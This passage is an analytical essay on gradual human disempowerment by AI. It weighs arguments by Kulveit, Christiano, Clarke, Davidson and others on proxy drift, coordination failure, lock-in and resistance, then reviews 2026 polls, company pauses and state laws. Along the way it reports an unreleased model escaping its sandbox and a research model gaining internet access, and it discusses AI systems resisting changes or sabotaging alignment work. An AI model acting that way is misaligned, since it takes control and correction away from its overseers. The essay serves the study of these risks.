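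In reply to another critic, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* admitted to having little idea what their own shares were doing, and thought that many chief executives didn't understand most of what went on in their companies. The critic agreed, but said companies still mostly serve their shareholders, which is why people buy shares. Shareholders can spend their dividends on art today, the critic argued, and it's unclear what would stop them later. The critic added that if people were starving while the state built gold statues to AI gods, a politician could win an election by promising to end the building. The critic asked for a story, even a caricature, in which each step was plausible and power didn't end up with shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians.

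In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz rejects the assumption that whoever owns an AI controls it. He expects owners to let their systems act independently because this is more efficient, and expects those who don't to lose out to competitors. On this account, owners can lose control even if the systems never disobey, revolt or conspire. But an owner can let a system act independently and still take the profits, as investors in a fund do. To show that nobody controls the system, Mowshowitz also needs to explain why the owners can't get their money back or why they never ask for it.

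Rules could explain it. Suppose half of the world's invested wealth belongs to funds that pay half of their returns to people. The other half belongs to foundations whose charters require them to reinvest everything. Both earn 10% a year, so the funds grow by 5% and the foundations by 10%:

| Year | Foundations' share of wealth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 25 | 76% |
| 50 | 91% |
| 100 | 99% |

No trustee needs to want this result. Each one follows the charter, perhaps because a court would remove anyone who took the money, and the AI managers do as the trustees ask. Nobody receives the profits. The foundations act as though they were seeking growth, although no person or AI system in them values growth for its own sake.

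When the banker Peter Thellusson died in 1797, his will left most of his fortune to accumulate for generations before his descendants could have it. People feared that it would grow large enough to threaten the country's economy, and in 1800 Parliament restricted such arrangements in future wills. Decades of lawsuits then consumed much of the growth. This historical case supports the critics, because people noticed the danger and changed the law. But they could do so only because they controlled a parliament that could override the will.

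Christiano made a more general objection to Critch's production web. Competition forces companies to produce without forcing anyone in them to value production above everything else. If every machine in a company wants to benefit the shareholders, that goal shouldn't disappear when the machines work together. If it does, either some machine has come to value production for its own sake, which is a failure of alignment, or the group has somehow come to pursue a goal of its own. Christiano said Critch hadn't explained how the second could happen.

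Under an informal definition in Critch's post, a process could count as an agent running on other agents if its boundaries cut across theirs and it tends to keep working when someone interferes with one of them. A university can meet this description, since it carries on after every professor and president has been replaced. Critch advised against treating such processes as agents because he thought it would cause more confusion than it was worth. The foundations show that it isn't necessary either, since fixed rules and compound growth are enough as long as nobody can change the rules.

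Another commenter questioned whether companies aim to benefit shareholders even now. Companies aim to raise the value of their shares, which isn't the same thing. For example, a company that pollutes a river may raise its share price while poisoning some of its shareholders. An AI perfectly loyal to the share price would do this more effectively. This is also proxy drift, but the proxy is in company law rather than in the AI's training.

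Even if the critics are right, the result could be an existential catastrophe. If a few people ruled forever, almost everyone else would lose the ability to steer the future. Loyal AI might make this easier, since rulers wouldn't need loyal soldiers. But this would be a conflict between people, not a coordination failure.

### How good, for whom, and in which institutions?

The optimistic arguments depend on AI being able to predict slow damage to institutions. A commenter trying to restate Kulveit's position contrasted two views of whether it could. In the first view, a loyal AI with general human abilities would notice the problem if people could, so there is little point in worrying about it now. In the second, AI has uneven abilities because companies build what sells, and it may lack the skills for problems that are hard to learn from training data. A system might also seem perfectly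 loyal for years before its faults appear. Another commenter replied that even gradual progress on alignment could be fast enough to fix this within months or years.

*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reaches a related conclusion from an optimistic perspective. Redwood expects it to become increasingly uncompetitive not to defer to AI, which would mean letting AI systems do nearly all the work of building their successors, managing risks and making strategic decisions. It recommends deferring to systems only slightly more capable than this work requires. Those systems would already have to be good at strategy, one of the skills the market might fail to supply.

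The arguments also differ in who needs access to good AI. Shulman's requires that a few governments have it, and Greenblatt's requires that some of the people who already hold power have it. Neither kind of access protects everyone else. One commenter suggested that the richest people's AI advisers could use strategies that only the rich can afford, leaving more than 99% of humanity without influence. A co-author of Kulveit's noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI or Anthropic, whatever their AI advisers told them. Another participant replied that such restrictions apply at least as strongly to AI systems. They are therefore a reason to expect power to go to investors favoured by the law rather than to AI systems.

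Two papers treat differing interests as the main problem. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that a system can serve its shareholders well and still be badly misaligned with the other people it affects, so institutions have to decide whose interests count. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that some communities are already losing control because AI companies have different goals from theirs. In both cases, some people lose control to other people, which fits the critics' prediction better than Kulveit's.

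*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) is closer to Kulveit's view. It argues that individually aligned systems can form harmful groups, and that even an aligned group can cause harm once it interacts with people and institutions. Single-single alignment therefore doesn't guarantee a good outcome, but Greenblatt never claimed that it did, and the argument doesn't show that a bad outcome is likely.

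Both sides also make assumptions about today's institutions. Greenblatt assumes that the people at the top can still change the rules when they see that they are losing power. Kulveit and colleagues assume that institutions serve people fairly well today because they need them. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions this second assumption and argues that if it is wrong, everything that follows from it must be reconsidered. If institutions already serve people badly, AI loyal to them is more dangerous, but people also have less control left to lose.

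*Position*, the 2025 conference version of the paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, argues that failures in the economy, culture and politics can reinforce one another until people's loss of influence is effectively irreversible. Davidson wondered why the three wouldn't instead keep one another in good condition, since they start that way. For example, voters can use their money to defend their rights, and use those rights to protect their money. The same links could work in either direction, so the outcome depends on how severe the first failure is and whether people respond before it spreads.

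## Would people notice the drift and act together in time?

If failures can spread between the economy, culture and politics, a lot depends on how soon people respond to the first one. To respond together, they must see that something is wrong, agree that it is serious, and know that enough others agree, since few people will support a campaign or treaty they expect to fail. They must also still have the means to act. Proxy drift could weaken all four conditions.

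### Seeing the problem and agreeing about it

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano doubts that there will be "any discrete point where consensus recognizes" that things have gone wrong. Drift consists of many small changes, most of which improve the figures people use to judge how things are going. A flood or a bank failure, by contrast, happens on a particular day, and people can start debating the response right away.

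People can catch a bad proxy if someone inside the institution talks. *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) gives the example of CompStat, a crime-tracking system in American police departments that affects officers' pay and promotion. One year, New York's reported crime was down 80%, but officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%. Clarke worried that AI systems would be harder to question. Shah replied that researchers can inspect an AI system more easily than a human brain, so a department that replaced its officers one by one with AI systems might be no harder to understand. He thought a single system that replaced the whole department would probably be harder to understand.

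The speed of change also matters. If it is very fast, the first clear warning may come too late, and if it is very slow, people may get no clear warning or may ignore the ones they get. Clarke suspects that governments would have done more about climate change if its effects had appeared sooner. Christiano adds that people who are good at stopping small failures may never see a medium-sized one that would make them act. He was writing about influence-seeking systems, but the same could happen with drift. For example, a ministry that quickly corrects every mistake newspapers report will seem to be in control of its software, even if the software is drifting.

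Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the loss of human influence. Statisticians could track AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and the complexity of new laws, as a sign of whether people can still understand them. These figures might reveal a trend long before a crisis, but they are also proxies. If a government promised that humans would make at least half of all decisions, officials could meet the target by signing more papers without reading them.

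Even people who notice the same changes may disagree about whether they are bad. Clarke points out that it is easier to argue from things that can be measured. Those who think all is well can cite growth, health and safety, while those who are worried may have only a vague sense that life could be better. Misinformation can make this worse by dividing people's attention, even if nobody believes it.

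People may also not want to know about the drift. Davidson is sceptical of gradual disempowerment, but in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* he tries to construct the most convincing version of it. In that version, most people choose AI systems that play down the danger. Some companies still sell truthful systems, but most people deny that these are more truthful and treat warnings from those who use them as an attack on their own status. They also ignore rigorous studies showing that their own AI has worse judgement, partly because it is still accurate about anything they can check.

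Agreement isn't enough if people agree on something false, like the two states that carefully negotiated their way into handing over their economies.

### Knowing that others agree

Suppose 100 people dislike a new automated court, but most will protest only if enough others already are. One person will protest alone, another needs to see one protester, another needs to see two, and so on up to 99. The first protester brings out the second, those two bring out the third, and eventually all 100 are in the street. But if the person who needed to see one protester instead needs to see two, nobody joins the first protester. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used an example like this in 1978 to show that two crowds with almost identical opinions can behave very differently.

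A news feed that hid the first protest from one person could have the same effect. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems increasingly to select, interpret and personalise what people read and watch. Neighbours with the same worry might then never find out about each other. But the example also shows that a small change can set off a protest nobody saw coming.

### Still being able to act

People may agree to act only after they have lost the means to do so. Kulveit and colleagues describe protest and revolt as a last resort, the threat of which has made governments cautious throughout history. Automating the police and the army would weaken that threat, and a government might also use AI to predict unrest and stop it before it grew.

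Dependence can have the same result without repression. Clarke asks what would happen if researchers found that using electricity would eventually make the future worse. People would probably try to modify the grid and discredit the research, but they would be unlikely to give up electricity. Giving up AI could be even harder, especially if countries had saved money by closing the schools that train human doctors and lawyers.

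### How the drift could become permanent

Christiano's essay doesn't fully explain why people couldn't put things right later. Clarke lists five mechanisms that might prevent them:

| Mechanism | How it prevents a repair | Is it a collective action problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term incentives | Companies and governments that limit their use of AI lose profits or elections to those that don't | Yes |
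| Regulatory capture | People who profit from AI lobby against limits on it | Mainly a conflict of interests |
| Genuine ambiguity | Reasonable people can't tell whether the new arrangements are worse | No, but it makes collective action harder |
| Dependency | Society can't run without the systems, and people have lost the skills to replace them | No |
| Opposition | The systems resist changes that would lower their scores | No |

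Only one of the five is a collective action problem, although lobbying also succeeds partly because its opponents find it hard to organise. For instance, Facebook spent $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019, and no single user had enough at stake to oppose it.

Clarke uses the first three mechanisms to explain why people would keep relying on AI despite warnings, and uses dependency and opposition to explain why a delay would become permanent. In a comment, Shah said these two were his main reasons for expecting people to get stuck. If he is right, failure to cooperate mostly explains why people wait too long, not why they can't recover.

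The amount of opposition depends on the systems. Clarke thinks that a police system with the narrow task of minimising complaints by the end of the day might better protect people who don't complain. A more general system might divide its opponents or undermine their leaders. That would be close to seeking influence, which the premise excludes, so dependency is probably more important than opposition here.

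Clarke also looks for these mechanisms in history. Farming may have made people less healthy, but farming communities grew larger and displaced hunter-gatherers. After a few generations, the farmers had too many people to return to hunting and gathering and had probably lost some of the skills it required.

In New Zealand, Māori tribes traded land for British guns and tools, and tribes without guns were devastated in wars with their neighbours. The trade made Māori better off at first, and about 540 chiefs signed a treaty that they knew would bring more settlers. But in 1848 alone, the British bought over 30% of the country for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. Once the British were established, they broke agreements, confiscated land and fought wars to get more of it.

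The New Zealand case shows how rivalry and early benefits can lead people to give up something they can't get back. But the British wanted the land for themselves, which makes the case more like power-seeking AI. The adoption of farming is a better match because it didn't require anyone to seek control, though scholars dispute whether it made people less healthy.

Clarke chose cases in which people got stuck, and suggests looking for others in which they didn't. The ozone layer is one. In 1974, scientists warned that chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy it. Other scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and in 1987 governments agreed to limit the chemicals. They acted even though the damage was slow and invisible, so gradual problems aren't hopeless. However, companies could develop substitutes for the chemicals, and scientists could measure ozone directly,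 whereas nobody has an instrument that measures whether a society still controls its future.

### When economy, culture and state stop correcting one another

Today, voters can ask the state to regulate companies that harm people, and journalists can expose the state's abuses of power. Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why these checks might stop working.

The same links can spread harm. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence politicians and public opinion. Companies that profit from replacing workers could use the same methods to weaken laws that protect workers, then spend the extra profits on more lobbying.

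Fixing one problem can also create another. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the state taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People can buy things again, but they now rely on the state for income, and it no longer needs their taxes. If the state restricts AI-made culture to protect people from manipulation, it gains power over what they read and believe. Giving voters more power over the state would reduce that danger, but would also make the state more vulnerable to AI's influence on voters' opinions.

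People also cannot count on one part of society staying healthy enough to rescue the others, because companies, states and individuals all have reasons to move in the same direction at the same time. Companies want the profits from AI, states fear falling behind, and many individuals enjoy AI companions.

How much influence people lose depends on the strength of the links. Suppose people start with 100 points of influence over their society and lose 10, and each round of losses causes another half as large. The later losses are 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, and the total approaches 20. If each round is 80% as large as the last, the total approaches 50. At 90%, it approaches 100, so people eventually lose all their influence. Nobody knows the real percentage, and Kulveit and colleagues don't give one. Their argument shows how losses could spread, but not that they would keep spreading until people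 had no influence left.

### Is the coordination failure a cause or an effect?

If drift weakens people's ability to act together, then a failure to coordinate is partly a result of drift. Similarly, untreated HIV damages the immune system, so people who have it often die of infections that a healthy immune system would have stopped.

Suppose governments have a 40% chance of failing to agree on limits before they depend on AI, and a 90% chance twenty years later, because by then their citizens no longer agree on the facts and their officials can't draft a workable rule without AI. If they fail then, poor coordination is still the immediate cause. But drift added 50 of the 90 percentage points, so naming coordination failure as the cause leaves out most of the explanation. The unity test can't show this, because it assumes that people can act together and doesn't cover how they might have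 lost that ability.

The other 40 points were there from the start. Governments can't blame drift for their failure to agree while people still understand what is happening and could still manage without the systems.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes one way the ability to respond might decay. Institutions give money and attention to visible crises, so experts who might have spotted slower dangers leave or move to emergency work. In Sahoo's model, people's capacity to challenge AI decisions falls by 8% a year if AI makes all the decisions, and by another 9% if people don't use that capacity. With both losses, half of it is gone in under four years.

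These numbers deserve little weight. Sahoo borrows the rates from research on subjects such as outsourcing and memory, and the formula assumes that capacity can never recover. The historical check is also faulty, because Sahoo puts America's preventive spending in 2007 at both $150 billion and about 86% of the federal budget, which was well over $2 trillion. The idea that emergencies crowd out prevention is still plausible, and so is one of Sahoo's remedies, a prevention budget that politicians can't divert during a crisis.

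### Would people put up with it?

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts like the one by Kulveit and colleagues contain only reinforcing feedback, in which each loss leads to further losses. Jedlička argues that these accounts treat people as onlookers and leave out conflict, mobilisation and backlash.

People have often resisted new technology. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Other opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike or tried to corrupt the data that companies use for training. Jedlička thinks that resistance may grow, and that skilled professionals who lose their jobs to AI may be better at organising than earlier workers were.

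People also react to what they expect. If customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. A prediction that humans will lose control to AI could have the opposite effect, because people who believe it may act to prevent that loss. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the case where people expect very powerful AI and react strongly enough to redirect the technology. This could happen before such AI exists, and might stop anyone from building it.

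He also doubts that every country would follow the same path. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and China's Communist Party keeps tight control of the economy. Some countries might therefore keep more human control than others, and their example could help the rest. But this would last only if the more cautious countries could keep up, or defend themselves after falling behind.

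Resistance could greatly limit how far losses spread. In the example where each loss leads to another 90% as large, suppose that protests, strikes and new laws win back 40% of the previous loss in each round. Each net loss is then half as large as the one before, and people lose 20 points in total instead of 100. If drift has already halved the resistance, they lose about 33 points.

Jedlička's criticism is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss checks and balances and the possibility of revolt, and argue that AI would weaken both. But they say much less about how people might adapt, and he is right that this makes their story look smoother than real history.

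Resistance can fail, however. Parliament made breaking textile machines punishable by death in 1812, the government sent soldiers against the Luddites, and the machines spread anyway. Jedlička accepts that such revolts often had little lasting effect and that a suppressed uprising can strengthen the people in power. He also warns against survivorship bias, since societies have often recovered in the past but may not recover from AI. He allows that events could follow the gradual story for a long time before a sudden revolt. By then people might depend on the systems too much for it to succeed.

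People might also resist the wrong thing. Jedlička points out that when companies cut jobs, whom the public blames matters more than whether AI was responsible. Anger about jobs could slow AI down, but it wouldn't help anyone identify which measures had stopped tracking what people want.

Davidson is optimistic for a different reason. He thinks people can study a gradual loss of control as it happens and respond with the help of much better AI, whereas they have to prepare for an AI takeover or a coup in advance, because it may be too late to respond once it is obvious. If everyone were about to lose power, they would all have a very strong reason to stop it, and Davidson thinks only a few governments and companies would need to cooperate. He concludes that most of the work on gradual loss of control can wait.

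He also doubts that AI systems would stay slightly misaligned for long because, like Shulman, he expects fairly well-aligned systems to help make better-aligned ones. If that kept failing, the systems would probably be sabotaging the work, and the danger would then be power-seeking AI instead of drift.

This is a good reason not to treat catastrophe as inevitable. But people can deal with problems as they appear only if they recognise them in time to fix them. In the example of the two goods, the losses were smallest when they were easiest to reverse. Australia and the Netherlands took years to stop welfare policies whose mistakes outsiders could understand without help from AI. Even someone who agrees with Davidson has a reason to start measuring human influence now, because a later decline will be hard to recognise without a baseline.

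### Public and legal responses in 2026

In a September 2026 survey of 2,140 American adults, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Majorities of both parties said too fast, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Worried people can also learn from published polls like this that others share their concern.

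They agree much less about who should act. AP-NORC found that 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. When Fox News asked voters in December 2025 who should oversee AI, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he worries that China would gain an advantage.

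These worries predate that summer's security incidents. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reported a figure of 63% from a February survey. But people can think AI is moving too fast because of jobs, electricity use or killer robots. One truck driver told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. The polls show general unease that might support action against drift, but they don't show that many people have noticed drift itself.

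AI companies have responded mostly to visible incidents. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused some of its training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed testing environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that OpenAI's Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the safeguards it has since adopted, including containing models during research and monitoring them closely once staff use them.

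Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies, though agreement might be difficult. The proposed pause was a response to fears about escaping models and other catastrophic risks, not about institutions slowly drifting away from what people want.

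State laws have a similar focus. According to *New York RAISE Act*, published by The Paypers in November 2026, California has since January 2026 required large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline. But if a health ministry slowly stopped understanding its own software, there might never be an incident to report.

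Congress had passed none of the three main federal AI proposals by 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. The proposals would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. One, still a discussion draft, would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow.

Such a limit could help against drift even if lawmakers adopted it out of fear of hacking. It would give people more time to learn what their proxies leave out before handing over more decisions. OpenAI's pause in September lasted less than two weeks, which is far too short for that. If companies succeed in preventing escapes and break-ins, people may reasonably trust AI more and delegate more to it. The incidents that now push governments to act would then become rarer while dependence on AI increased.
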